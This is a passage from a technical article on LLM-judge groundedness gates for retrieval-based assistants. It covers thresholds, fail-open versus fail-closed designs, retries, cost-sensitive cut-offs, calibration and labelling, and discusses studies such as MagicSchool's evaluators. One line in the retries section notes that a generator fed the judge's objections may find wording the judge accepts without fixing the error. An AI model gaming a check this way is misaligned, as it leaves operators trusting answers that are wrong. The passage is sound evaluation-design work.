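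Google Cloud's grounding check has a "citation threshold", 0.6 by default, which controls how strong the evidence must be before the service cites it for a claim. This threshold doesn't block answers. The service also returns a support score for the whole answer, which is roughly the share of supported claims. In one example, an answer correctly names James Cameron as the director of *Titanic* but wrongly lists Brad Pitt as one of its stars. The answer scores 0.54, and the false sentence gets no citation. To block that answer, the operator has to add a rule that uses the support score. Fully supported answers in the same examples score between 0.95 and 0.99, so a rule that required a score of 1 would block them all.

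### Four decisions instead of two

Zeloni and colleagues use four results in AGO, their release gate: promote, manual review, block and not evaluable. AGO runs several checks on each test case, including the LLM judge and simpler rules, such as a search for forbidden phrases. The operator puts each check in one of three modes. A failure in "observe" mode appears in the report but has no effect, while the other two modes are "review" and "block". AGO then applies the first line that fits:

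1. If no check produced a result, the case is not evaluable.
2. If a check in block mode failed, or any check on a fixed critical list, the result is block.
3. If a check in review mode failed, the result is manual review.
4. Otherwise, the result is promote.

The critical list includes missing documents, the wrong version of a source, leaked personal data and badly formatted output. These failures block a case even if someone has set the check to "observe" by mistake.

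AGO combines the case results just as cautiously. One blocked case blocks the whole version. If no case is evaluable, the version is not evaluable either. Otherwise, if any case needs review or is not evaluable, the version goes to manual review. AGO promotes a version only when every case has the result "promote".

An imperfect judge will almost never pass every answer, even when all of them are grounded. Suppose the shop tests 200 questions, every answer is grounded, and the judge wrongly fails 5% of grounded answers. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that all 200 pass is 0.95^200, or less than 1 in 20,000. Nearly every version would therefore go to a person in review mode and be blocked in block mode. Zeloni and colleagues intend people to make the final decision, and they let a judge block only after it has passed a validation test. A shop that wants to release good versions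 automatically would need a rule based on the share of answers that pass.

### When there is no valid score

A missing score is different from a bad one. Suppose the judge scores 90 of 100 answers, with an average of 0.90, and crashes on the other ten. If the software counts the crashes as zeros, the average falls to 0.81 and the generator seems to have got worse. If it counts them as perfect scores, the average rises to 0.91. Neither average is an accurate measure of the generator, so the report should give the 0.90 and state that ten answers have no score.

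Malformed output can do more damage. A judge meant to score from 0 to 1 might switch to a scale of 0 to 100 and return 20 for a poor answer. Software that reduces every value above 1 to 1 would record this as a perfect score. AGO accepts values from −0.01 to 1.01, only to allow for rounding errors, and moves those outside the 0 to 1 scale to the nearest valid score. It marks anything else as a judge error and sends the case to manual review.

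The same applies to the judge's input. If the returns policy doesn't reach the judge, a score of zero for "You have 30 days" doesn't measure whether the answer is grounded. While preparing to test judges, Zeloni and colleagues found that a bug in their own software had silently limited the number of documents the judge received. They state that missing evidence can lead only to "not evaluable" or "manual review", but their critical list contradicts this by blocking any case where a required document is missing. Blocking is safe, but a fault in the logs can then block a good version, so whoever reviews the block needs to see the reason for it.

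Sometimes the check never runs. An operator can attach Microsoft's groundedness control to an agent in its Foundry service, but the control takes effect only for models. Rasa's groundedness test skips fixed, prewritten replies unless the operator names them as a source to check. Operators can test for such gaps by sending a deliberately false answer, such as the 60-day returns period, through the finished system to see whether the gate blocks it.

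A runtime gate also needs a rule for when the judge times out or crashes while a customer is waiting. It can fail open, which delivers the answer unchecked, or fail closed, which blocks it.

LiteLLM's check fails open. If the call to the judge fails or LiteLLM can't read the verdict, it logs a warning and returns the answer. The setting "on_failure: block" doesn't prevent this, because it applies only to answers that the judge has scored below the threshold.

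We can calculate the effect of either choice from the shop's original table. Suppose the judge now times out on a random 2% of the 1,000 answers.

| | Leak rate | False-block rate | Change per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge always responds | 20.0% | 5.0% | – |
| 2% time out, gate fails open | 21.6% | 4.9% | about 2 more leaks, 1 fewer false block |
| 2% time out, gate fails closed | 19.6% | 6.9% | about 17 more false blocks, 0.4 fewer leaks |

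Youden's J falls from 0.75 to 0.735 whether the gate fails open or closed, because the gate has no basis for deciding on an answer without a score. Failing open increases leaks, while failing closed increases false blocks. A shop might accept two more leaks to avoid 17 false blocks, but a hospital probably would not. The difference is much larger during a complete outage, when failing open delivers every ungrounded answer and failing closed delivers nothing.

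Timeouts may not be random either. Long answers with many documents probably take longest to judge, and they contain more claims that could be wrong. If so, failing open would let through more ungrounded answers than the table shows. AGO's rule-based checks can fail open or closed, and they record every timeout, so an operator can at least see which answers went unchecked.

### What retries do

When the gate blocks an answer, the software can have the generator produce another. This helps if the evidence contains an answer and the generator happened to miss it the first time. If the evidence contains no answer, a retry creates another chance for the judge to pass an invented one.

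Suppose a customer asks whether the shop repairs shoes, and no document mentions repairs. The generator invents an answer every time, and the judge lets 20% of ungrounded answers through. The gate blocks all of three independent attempts with a probability of 0.8^3, or about 51%. The chance that the customer receives an invented answer is therefore:

1 − 0.8^3 = 0.488, or about 49%

With five attempts, the risk is 67%. To keep the risk at 20% over three attempts, the shop would need a judge with a leak rate of about 7%.

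This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. If the generator repeats the same answer and the judge repeats the same score, retries leave the risk at 20%. Real systems probably fall in between. Giving the generator the judge's objections can help it correct a mistake, but may also help it find wording that the judge accepts without correcting it.

Now suppose the evidence does contain the answer, and the generator gives a grounded one 90% of the time. With the shop's error rates, each attempt has three possible results:

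- The gate delivers a grounded answer: 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5%.
- The gate delivers an ungrounded answer: 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%.
- The gate blocks the answer: the remaining 12.5%.

Retries are worthwhile here because allowing up to three attempts raises the chance of a grounded answer to 97.5% and the chance of an ungrounded one to only 2.3%.

The shop can't tell these situations apart from its error rates. Its original table, with 100 ungrounded answers in 1,000, would look the same if every answer had a 10% chance of being wrong or if 100 questions had no answer in the evidence and the generator handled the other 900 perfectly. Retries have very different effects in the two cases:

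| Per 1,000 questions | One attempt | Three attempts, any answer can go wrong | Three attempts, 100 questions have no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded answer delivered | 855 | 975 | 900 |
| Ungrounded answer delivered | 20 | 23 | 49 |
| Nothing delivered | 125 | 2 | 51 |

The number of customers who receive an invented answer more than doubles in the last column. A log that treats each attempt as a separate answer would still show a leak rate of 20%, so the operator should count leaks per question.

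The best remedy is to let the generator report that it has no answer. For Dialogflow CX, Google Cloud recommends that custom prompts tell the model to return "NOT_ENOUGH_INFORMATION" when it can't answer from the sources. The software then treats the question as unanswered, and the operator can set it to send a prepared reply or transfer the customer instead of trying again.

### Rewriting or investigating again

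Kamelhar's GSAR, which checks reports by agents that investigate computer faults, delivers a report that scores 0.80 or more and otherwise retries in one of two ways. If the score is at least 0.65 but below 0.80, an LLM rewrites the report using the same evidence, which takes one extra LLM call and no tool calls. Below 0.65, the agents revise their plan and investigate again, which typically costs ten to a hundred times as much as a rewrite. The report that scored 0.76 in the earlier example would be rewritten.

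The middle band is useful when the evidence is sound but the report overstates it. Kamelhar writes that this is the most common failure in production, but gives no figures. In the FEVER test where GSAR approved 100 of 200 claims, it would have rewritten only 8 of the remaining reports and investigated the other 92 again. Few scores fell in the middle band because each report contained only one claim. More did when a model wrote longer summaries with deliberate errors.

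The score depends only on how the judge classifies the claims, so to improve it honestly, the rewrite has to change or remove a claim. For example, it could turn "a background job caused the fault" into "the logs don't show what caused the fault". Kamelhar describes the rewrite as leaving the set of claims unchanged, but taken literally, that would make the rewrite almost useless.

The operator limits how often the agents may investigate again. With a limit of two, they investigate at most three times. If the report still fails, GSAR returns it flagged as "degraded". GSAR therefore never blocks a report, and any person or program that ignores the flag will treat a failed report as a good one. Operators should also limit rewrites, because the published algorithm doesn't count them towards the limit and would keep rewriting a report forever if it scored 0.70 every time.

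GSAR also investigates again when it can't parse the judge's output. This prevents an accidental pass, but if the judge is broken, the agents will repeat a lot of work on a report that may have been fine. Calling the judge again first would take much less compute.

### Counting what gets through

Retries and deletions can improve a pass rate while giving users less information. *VERITYGATE* (Gupta, 2026) measured both. It checks explanations of credit card recommendations. A conventional program chooses the best cards for a customer's spending, and an LLM explains the choice in a list of claims. The LLM must declare the evidence, names and numbers behind each claim.

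VERITYGATE uses fixed rules instead of an LLM judge. It checks that the cited evidence exists, that the declared names and numbers appear on lists of allowed values, and that each type of claim cites the right type of evidence. For instance, a claim that a card is worth its annual fee must cite a fee calculation. VERITYGATE can return the errors to the LLM for one repair attempt. It then deletes every claim that still fails.

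Gupta tested three LLMs on 150 cases each, with and without the repair attempt:

| Generator | Claims that passed, without → with repair | Verified claims per explanation, without → with repair |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.7% → 28.0% | 1.60 → 1.74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.1% → 41.3% | 4.29 → 3.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.1% → 54.3% | 7.15 → 6.67 |

The pass rate rose for all three models, although Llama's increase could be chance. But Llama and Sonnet delivered fewer verified claims. Sonnet's average fell from about 13.7 claims per explanation to 12.3, a loss of about one failing claim and half a verified one. The pass rate rose because failing claims fell faster than verified ones. A second repair attempt with Sonnet made no clear difference to the pass rate.

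VERITYGATE's selection rule may contribute to the loss. After a repair, VERITYGATE keeps whichever list has fewer failing claims. A list with three good claims and no bad ones would replace a list with eight good claims and one bad one, even though it would have deleted the bad claim anyway. Keeping the list with more verified claims would avoid this.

Choosing a generator by pass rate alone can also be a mistake, because the one with the higher pass rate may give users fewer verified claims. Gupta ran GPT-4o-mini without the full evidence, giving it only the goal, the chosen cards and a short summary of the result. Before any repair, 26.1% of its claims passed, compared with 19.7% when it had the full evidence. But it wrote fewer claims without the evidence, so users would have received 1.29 verified claims per explanation instead of 1.60.

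Averages also don't show how many users receive nothing. With the evidence and one repair attempt, 24.7% of GPT-4o-mini's explanations had no verified claims left, compared with 1.3% of Sonnet's. A gate that deletes unverified claims therefore needs a fallback message for explanations left empty.

These percentages don't measure how often the models invented facts. VERITYGATE rejects "2400.0" if the allowed value is "2400.00", and after the repair attempt, at least 97% of each model's failing claims cited the wrong type of evidence. VERITYGATE can also pass a false statement if the LLM leaves the relevant name or number out of its declaration. Even with a perfect check, a generator could score 100% by making one safe claim and stopping.

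## What a threshold trades away

In an invented example, an online pharmacy has an assistant that answers questions about deliveries and medicines. Staff check 1,000 of its answers by hand and find 950 grounded and 50 ungrounded. They then sort the answers by the judge's score.

### Overlapping scores

| Judge's score | Grounded answers | Ungrounded answers | Share ungrounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.6 | 19 | 22 | 54% |
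| 0.6 to 0.7 | 19 | 8 | 30% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 57 | 10 | 15% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 285 | 7 | 2.4% |
| 0.9 to 1 | 570 | 3 | 0.5% |

Low scores are a real warning sign here, but every band contains both kinds of answer, so no threshold can separate them. A sweep, which tries one threshold after another on the same answers, gives the choices the pharmacy actually has:

| Threshold | Leaks | Leak rate | False blocks | False-block rate |
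|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 28 | 56% | 19 | 2% |
| 0.7 | 20 | 40% | 38 | 4% |
| 0.8 | 10 | 20% | 95 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 3 | 6% | 380 | 40% |

A higher threshold blocks everything a lower one does, plus the answers that score between the two. Those answers include both grounded and ungrounded ones, so leaks fall and false blocks rise. As the threshold rises, stopping each further leak also means blocking more grounded answers. Going from 0.6 to 0.7 blocks about two more grounded answers for each extra ungrounded one. The ratio is nearly six from 0.7 to 0.8 and about 41 from 0.8 to 0.9.

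*Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (2026) measured this kind of overlap in a simpler gate, which has no judge and ran on a Raspberry Pi 5, a very small computer. The gate compares the user's question with the closest passage in its documents and declines to answer if the similarity is too low. The average similarity was 0.60 for questions the documents could answer, 0.56 for questions on a familiar subject whose answer was missing from the documents, and 0.44 for questions on unrelated subjects.

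Thresholds that kept 91% of the answerable questions let through 12% of the unrelated questions and 72% of the familiar-looking ones. Any single leak rate is an average across such kinds of question, so it depends on how many of each the test contained.

### The curve behind AUROC

Each threshold in the sweep gives one point on a graph, with the false-block rate on the horizontal axis and the share of ungrounded answers caught on the vertical axis. The pharmacy's threshold of 0.8 is at (10%, 80%). A threshold that passes everything is at (0%, 0%), and one that blocks everything is at (100%, 100%). The line through the points is the ROC curve, and the area under it is the AUROC. Joining the pharmacy's points with straight lines gives an AUROC of 0.90.

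An AUROC of 0.90 is good, but the pharmacy will use only one point on the curve. Of that 0.90, 0.58 comes from the part of the curve where the gate would block more than 40% of grounded answers, which few businesses would accept. A judge could improve there and raise its AUROC without changing any decision the pharmacy cares about.

A threshold can also sit at a good point on one curve and a bad point on another. Zeloni and colleagues tested GPT-4o at a threshold of 0.8 on the 12 datasets in their benchmark:

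| Dataset | AUROC | MCC at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| TechQA | 0.802 | 0.393 |
| DelucionQA | 0.800 | 0.166 |
| PubMedQA | 0.665 | 0.311 |

The judge ranked answers equally well on DelucionQA and TechQA, but its decisions agreed with the labels much better on TechQA. It ranked answers worse on PubMedQA than on DelucionQA, yet its decisions still agreed with the labels better on PubMedQA. The threshold may not explain the whole difference, because each dataset supplied only 100 answers and MCC also depends on the share of ungrounded answers.

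Moving the threshold can help only if the scores rank answers well. Zeloni and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 for the weaker GPT-4.1-nano, and MCC never rose above 0.17.

*MAM-AI* (2026) describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar and reaches a similar conclusion about a gate on retrieved passages. The best similarity measure had an AUROC of 0.72 for telling relevant passages from irrelevant ones. The paper cites a rule of thumb that a score needs an AUROC of about 0.80 before a single cut-off is accurate enough to use. That rule may help to exclude very weak scores, but DelucionQA shows that reaching 0.80 isn't enough.

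Bunched scores also leave few useful thresholds to try in a sweep. In *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026), GPT-5-mini rated 2,284 items from benchmarks in mathematics, science, coding and instruction following. On a scale from 1.0 to 2.0, it gave 82.1% of them exactly 2.0. On a scale from 0.74 to 8.74, the most common score accounted for only 25.6% of items, but extending the scale to 15.74 raised the figure to 42.0%. A wider scale therefore doesn't reliably spread the scores out.

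### How many blocks are right

Suppose the pharmacy chooses 0.8, which gives a leak rate of 20% and a false-block rate of 10%. The 1,000 answers then divide as follows:

- Of the 50 ungrounded answers, the gate blocks 40 and leaks 10.
- Of the 950 grounded answers, it blocks 95 and delivers 855.

The gate blocks 135 answers, of which 40 are ungrounded, so its precision is about 30%. The other 95 are grounded answers that it blocks by mistake. Of the 865 answers that customers receive, 10 are ungrounded, or about 1.2%, compared with 5% without a gate.

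Now suppose the pharmacy improves its generator, so that only 10 answers in 1,000 are ungrounded, while the gate's two error rates stay the same. The gate stops 8 of the 10 and wrongly blocks 99 of the 990 grounded answers. Only 8 of its 107 blocks, about 7%, are correct.

| Ungrounded answers per 1,000 | Stopped | Leaked | False blocks | Blocks that are right | Delivered answers that are ungrounded |
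|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 160 | 40 | 80 | 67% | 5.3% |
| 50 | 40 | 10 | 95 | 30% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 99 | 7% | 0.2% |

If b is the base rate, L the leak rate and F the false-block rate, then:

precision = b(1 − L) / [b(1 − L) + (1 − b)F]

When ungrounded answers are rare, the second term in the denominator dominates, and even a small false-block rate produces more false blocks than correct ones. When a better generator makes the share of correct blocks fall from 30% to 7%, staff who review the blocked answers could easily conclude, wrongly, that the judge has got worse.

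### What each mistake costs

Whether 95 false blocks are a fair price for stopping 40 ungrounded answers depends on what each mistake costs. Let c_B be the cost of a false block, c_L the cost of a leak, and p the probability that a particular answer is ungrounded. Blocking the answer is a mistake if it is grounded, so the expected cost of blocking is (1 − p) × c_B. Delivering it is a mistake if it is ungrounded, so the expected cost of delivering is p × c_L. Blocking is cheaper when

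p × c_L > (1 − p) × c_B

which rearranges to

p > c_B / (c_B + c_L)

In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derived the general form of this rule for any decision with two options. If a leak is 20 times as bad as a false block, the cut is 1/21, or about 4.8%. The pharmacy should then block an answer with a 6% chance of being ungrounded, even though it is very likely fine. If the two errors were equally bad, the cut would be 50%.

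*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses the same reasoning to score question-answering systems. A correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses four, and declining to answer scores zero, so answering is worthwhile only if the system is at least 80% confident. If a judge's scores were true probabilities, a threshold of 0.8 would therefore suit an operator for whom a leak is four times as bad as a false block. The pharmacy, where a leak is 20 times as bad, would need about 0.95.

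Elkan warns that both costs must be measured from the same baseline. Suppose the pharmacy sends every blocked question to a pharmacist, which costs £2, and an average leak costs £42 in refunds and complaints. A false block costs £2 more than delivering the answer, but a leak costs only £40 more than a block, because blocking would also have cost £2. The ratio is 20, not 21. The difference matters more when leaks cost less. If a leak cost £4, it would cost only £2 more than a block, so the right cut would be 50%. Putting £4 into the formula would give 33%. Elkan found a similar mistake in a widely used dataset on bank loans. The dataset's cost table included a cost for refusing a good customer but none for refusing a bad one, although the bank has the same amount of money after either refusal.

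The harm from an error also varies between answers, since a wrong dose can kill while a wrong delivery date is annoying. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) allows for a separate threshold for each case. If a leak on a delivery question is five times as bad as a false block, the pharmacy could set a threshold of 17% for those questions. It could send nearly all questions about doses to a pharmacist.

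The same paper describes a way to choose a threshold without the cost formula: take the probabilities the model gave its training cases as candidate thresholds, calculate the total cost of each on a separate set of labelled cases, and pick the cheapest. The same calculation works with raw judge scores, because it only counts mistakes. For the pharmacy's 1,000 answers, with the cost of one false block as the unit, the totals are:

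| Threshold | Leak costs 5 | Leak costs 20 | Leak costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| no gate | 250 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 0.6 | 159 | 579 | 2,819 |
| 0.7 | 138 | 438 | 2,038 |
| 0.8 | 145 | 295 | 1,095 |
| 0.9 | 395 | 440 | 680 |
| block everything | 950 | 950 | 950 |

The best threshold is 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on how many times worse it is to let an ungrounded answer through than to block a grounded one. Blocking every score band whose share of ungrounded answers exceeds a cutoff set by this ratio gives the same thresholds. At a ratio of 20, the cutoff is 4.8%. In the band just below 0.8, 15% of answers are ungrounded, compared with 2.4% in the band just above it, so the threshold is 0.8.

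The best threshold also changes with the base rate. If only 10 answers in 1,000 are ungrounded, the band from 0.7 to 0.8 contains about 2 ungrounded answers and 59 grounded ones. Only 3.3% of the band is ungrounded, which is below the cut, so the pharmacy should lower its threshold to 0.7 and deliver those answers. This reduces the total cost from 139 to 120. The overall precision at 0.8 doesn't show that the threshold is too high. It is 7%, which is above the cut, but that means only that the gate is better than no gate, at a cost of 139 instead of 200.

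A release gate makes a similar trade when it decides whether a new version is worse than the old one. Zeloni and colleagues simulated a gate with test sets of 20 to 200 cases. The gate estimates the probability that the new version's pass rate is more than three points lower, and sends the version to a person if that probability is above a set limit. With a limit of 50%, it released 30–44% of versions that were really five points worse, depending on the size of the test set. Lowering the limit to 40% reduced this to 22–35%. But the gate also sent more versions that were no worse to a person, with the share rising from 17–39% to 24–49%.

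### Scores and probabilities

The cost rule needs a real probability. As *To do or not to do* (2021) points out, a score that only ranks answers correctly isn't enough. Afrin and Shihab (2026) give the test for an LLM judge in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*: about 80% of the answers that score 0.8 should be correct. A judge that meets this standard across the scale is calibrated.

The pharmacy's judge isn't well calibrated. Almost 98% of the answers it scored between 0.8 and 0.9 were grounded. If the pharmacy treated the scores as probabilities, it would turn the 4.8% cut into a threshold of about 0.95 and block at least 380 grounded answers, whereas the cheapest threshold blocks only 95.

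Real models more often err in the other direction. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chances of settling open conjectures in geometry. Its average estimate on 87 of them was 62%, but it settled only nine, or 10%. It settled three of the eight conjectures it had given an 80% to 89% chance. Its AUROC was still 0.714, so the estimates could help somewhat in choosing which problems to try first. The model was predicting its own success rather than judging someone else's answer, but a judge's scores can be too high in the same way.

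Afrin and Shihab asked judges directly for the probability that an answer was correct. They measured the results with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Eight small open models averaged 0.414, much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far larger model, scored 0.232. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and found that newer ones are not always better calibrated.

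An operator can correct the scores with labelled answers. Temperature scaling, a common method, uses a single number to move all the scores towards 0.5 or away from it. For example, it might turn 0.99 into 0.82. This doesn't change the order of the answers or the AUROC. Platt scaling uses two numbers and can also shift all the scores up or down.

A correction that works for one task may not work for another. Afrin and Shihab fitted Platt scaling on one task and applied it to a different one, which made the probabilities worse in 34% of cases. Fitting it on just 16 labelled answers from the new task reduced this to 12%. Correcting the scores can also hurt if the threshold doesn't suit the new scores. In another test, they kept the threshold at 0.5 and corrected the scores with labels from other tasks. The share of answers accepted fell from 74% to 37%, and the average loss per decision rose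 from 0.507 to 0.728.

Even a well-calibrated score becomes wrong when the base rate changes. Elkan gives a formula for adjusting the score, which is easiest to use with odds. In the pharmacy's band from 0.7 to 0.8, the odds that an answer is ungrounded are 10 to 57, or 0.175. When the generator improves, the odds for all answers fall from 50:950 to 10:990, which is 0.19 of their old value. Multiplying 0.175 by 0.19 gives odds of about 0.034, or a probability of 3.3%, the same as the direct count. The formula assumes that grounded and ungrounded answers each keep the same distribution of scores. A new generator that makes subtler mistakes would break this assumption.

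A gate with one fixed threshold doesn't need perfect calibration across the whole scale. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) explains that the operator only needs to know which score corresponds to the threshold, since every other answer just has to fall on the correct side of it. Calibration across the whole scale becomes useful when costs or base rates change, because the operator can use it to calculate the new threshold. Other methods, such as the one in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), choose a threshold that keeps the judge's error rate below a set limit with high confidence.

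### Too many false alarms at MagicSchool

MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for teachers and pupils, had the problem that rare failures create. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's 21 evaluators, LLM judges that each look for one type of failure, such as unsafe replies to students, excessive praise, text that is too hard for the pupil's age, or ungrounded claims. The evaluators check answers afterwards rather than blocking them, and send suspected failures to analysts, who decide whether the product needs to change.

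Most of the flags were useless. Over six months, the evaluators flagged 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations, and a second LLM judge failed to confirm 94% of them. The team then made three changes:

- For most evaluators, the same judge checks an answer up to five times, and flags it only if every run finds a failure.
- Each evaluator uses whichever judge model suits its task best.
- Many of the rubrics now require a failure to be unambiguous, or to dominate the answer, before the judge can flag it.

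To measure the effect, the team used LLMs to generate 2,482 difficult but realistic prompts and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer them. The team ran all 21 evaluators on every answer, before and after the changes, and checked the flags.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Real failures among them | 24 | 43 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |

Running 21 evaluators on 2,482 answers produced about 52,000 verdicts. The original evaluators flagged 7.7% of them, which would be tolerable if failures were common. But only 24 of the flags were correct, so false alarms outnumbered correct flags by more than 160 to one.

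False alarms fell by 99% while detected failures rose. Changing a threshold can't do this, because it moves both in the same direction, so the judging itself probably improved. Part of the rise in detected failures may come from the checking, since people reviewed all the later flags by hand but used fixed rules to dismiss some of the earlier ones. The team also tuned the evaluators on the same 2,482 answers, so precision on new answers may be lower. It left out five other evaluators, which check whether an answer follows instructions, because they still flagged between 2% and 21% of answers after similar changes.

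Blocking an answer only when repeated runs of the judge all fail it acts much like lowering the threshold. If the pharmacy did this with three independent runs, the false-block rate would fall from 10% to 0.1%, but the leak rate would rise from 20% to 49%. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) uses the opposite rule, accepting computer code only if every judge approves it. Under the same assumption of independence, requiring all three of the pharmacy's runs to pass an answer would reduce leaks to 0.8% and raise false blocks to 27%.

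In practice, judges tend to repeat each other's mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine different models gave only about as much information as two independent ones. Runs of the same model probably have even more in common. When MagicSchool went from one run to three on three of its evaluators, without changing the rubrics, flags fell by about 40% on average. If the mistakes had been independent, they would have almost disappeared. Rohlfs and colleagues think the new rubrics were responsible for most of the overall improvement, though they didn't test each change separately.

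Softer rubrics and unanimous panels could also miss serious failures, so the team built a second set containing 570 egregious failures, 12 to 79 for each evaluator. The team rejected one version of the student safety rubric for passing an answer that ignored a pupil's distress. The final evaluators caught all 570 failures. Before the changes, the mathematics evaluator was the weakest, catching 73% of its cases.

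This is a sensible safeguard, but it provides little evidence about subtle failures. The team invented the cases, dropped any that people considered borderline, and kept only those that several LLM judges also recognised as failures, so a high score is likely. The small gate on the Raspberry Pi also did well on obvious cases but let through most of the subtle ones.

Before the changes, the evaluator for ungrounded claims flagged 4.15% of the 2,482 answers, or about 103. Afterwards it flagged none, while still catching every egregious case. The answers have no individual labels, so we can't tell from the study whether none contained an ungrounded claim or the evaluator missed them all. Of the 43 real failures the new evaluators found, 30 were malformed or cut-off answers, which are much easier to recognise than a plausible claim without support.

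Missing a subtle failure is less serious in MagicSchool's case than in a runtime gate, because separate safeguards protect MagicSchool's users and the evaluators only guide the analysts' work. Rohlfs and colleagues say that the unanimous rule would be wrong for front-line moderation. A pharmacy that used this rule would block fewer good answers, but more customers would receive invented advice about their medicines.

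## Measuring the gate and setting its threshold

The pharmacy could compare thresholds only because its staff had labelled 1,000 answers by hand. If the labels are wrong or too few, the error rates are wrong too, and so is any threshold the pharmacy bases on them.

### Building a labelled set

The core of a labelled set is a random sample of everything the generator wrote, taken before the gate acts so that it can include both false blocks (among the blocked answers) and leaks (among the delivered ones). The pharmacy should store each answer with its question, its evidence and the judge's score, because the documents may have changed by the time someone labels the answer.

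Two people then label each answer independently, without seeing the judge's verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which checks whether products recommended by LLMs exist in a catalogue, lists as a weakness that its labelling form showed the judge's verdict. Seeing the verdict pulls people's labels towards it and makes the judge look more accurate than it is.

*LabourCrew* (Faria, Moin and colleagues, 2026) describes a more careful procedure for checking 500 questions and reference answers about Bangladeshi labour law. Two reviewers checked every item and recorded their decisions before seeing each other's. Their agreement before discussion was 0.86 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. They then discussed their disagreements and, where the law was ambiguous, added a note instead of forcing a decision. The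 agreement from before the discussion is the figure to report, because afterwards the reviewers agree on nearly everything.

An agreement figure is hard to interpret without the counts behind it. In *EverydayGPT* (2026), two annotators looked for five kinds of error in 300 randomly chosen answers. The paper reports a kappa of 0.81 and no errors. These results are inconsistent, because kappa can be above zero only if both annotators flagged some of the same answers. Either some flags were removed before the final count, or the kappa comes from other answers.

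A random sample contains few difficult cases, so the pharmacy should add some, such as answers that drop a qualifier or score close to the threshold. These help settle the labelling rules and test a new judge prompt, but they distort the error rates unless the pharmacy weights each answer correctly.

Suppose staff label all 135 answers that the gate blocked at a threshold of 0.8, but only one in five of the 865 it delivered. They find 40 ungrounded answers among the blocked ones and 2 among the 173 delivered ones they labeled. Each delivered answer in the sample stands for five, so the estimate is 10 leaks out of 50 ungrounded answers, or 20%. Without this weighting, it would be 2 out of 42, or 5%. This method needs 308 labels instead of 1,000, but the estimated leak rate depends on only two answers. If there really were 10 leaks, staff would find none of them in about 11% of such samples.

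Recording whether the evidence contained an answer also helps, because retries are much riskier when it didn't. *The RAT* (von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues, 2026) studied which labels to collect for measuring how often a generator answers correctly when it has enough evidence and declines when it doesn't. For one of the generators, labelling only whether the evidence was sufficient gave 66% of the information that full labels would have given, compared with 29% for labelling only whether the answer was correct.

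Someone should read a few of the judge's verdicts before anyone labels hundreds of answers. *RAGAL* (2026) describes a technical support assistant at a government agency that can suggest fixes but can't carry them out. The first judge prompt compared the assistant's answers with what the human operator had done, so the judge penalised the assistant for suggesting instead of acting and reported a hallucination rate of 60%. A person found the mistake by checking 20 verdicts.

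### Matching averages can hide disagreement

Comparing a judge's average score with the average human score isn't enough to validate the judge. An evaluation of JAMN Bot, an assistant that answers university students' questions about postponing exams, shows why. In *Unjamming Deferrals*, Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026) had three people score the groundedness of 39 of the bot's answers from 0 to 2. GPT-5.4 then scored the same answers using the same rubric and retrieved text.

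The judge's average score was 1.667, close to the human average of 1.632. But the judge gave the same score as the human consensus on only 28 of the 39 answers, and kappa was 0.40, which is moderate agreement.

The averages match because errors in opposite directions cancel. If the judge scored six of the other 11 answers one point too high and five one point too low, its average would be off by only 1/39, or about 0.03. But a runtime gate acts on each answer separately, so any of those 11 errors could let an ungrounded answer through or block a grounded one.

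All three people gave the same score to 35 of the 39 answers, and kappa between pairs of them averaged 0.87. The judge differed from the people far more than they differed from each other, so a vague rubric doesn't explain much of its disagreement with them.

Errors also partly cancelled out in the catalogue study. The judge made 8 errors in one direction and 16 in the other, so the overall rate was off by only four percentage points. An operator should therefore report the full table of four outcomes, from which anyone can calculate both error rates.

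### How many answers to label

Suppose the pharmacy tests its gate on 30 ungrounded answers and the gate blocks them all. The leak rate may still be well above zero. If the true rate is L, the chance of seeing no leaks in 30 answers is (1 − L)^30. Setting this to 5% gives the highest leak rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

L = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%

So the pharmacy can be 95% confident only that fewer than about one in ten ungrounded answers gets through. The table gives the corresponding 95% limits for larger sets of ungrounded answers, and shows how many randomly sampled answers are needed to find each set if 5% of all answers are ungrounded.

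| Ungrounded answers tested, no leaks | Leak rate could still be | Random answers to label |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 600 |
| 59 | 5.0% | 1,180 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 2,000 |
| 299 | 1.0% | 5,980 |

Dividing 3 by the number of ungrounded answers gives a quick approximation. If an answer takes three minutes to label and two people label each one, the 2,000 answers in the third row take 200 hours. Measuring the leak rate takes more labeling as the generator improves, because ungrounded answers become rarer. At a base rate of 1%, finding 100 of them would take about 10,000 random answers.

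When the test does find leaks, the Clopper–Pearson interval extends the same reasoning. The pharmacy's 10 leaks among 50 ungrounded answers give a leak rate of 20%, with a 95% interval of 10% to 34%. Its false-block rate of 10% has a much narrower interval, 8% to 12%, because 950 of the 1,000 labeled answers were grounded.

The 300 error-free answers in *EverydayGPT* suggest that the base rate was probably below 1%. They can't be used to measure a leak rate, because none of them were ungrounded.

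### Choosing on one set and testing on another

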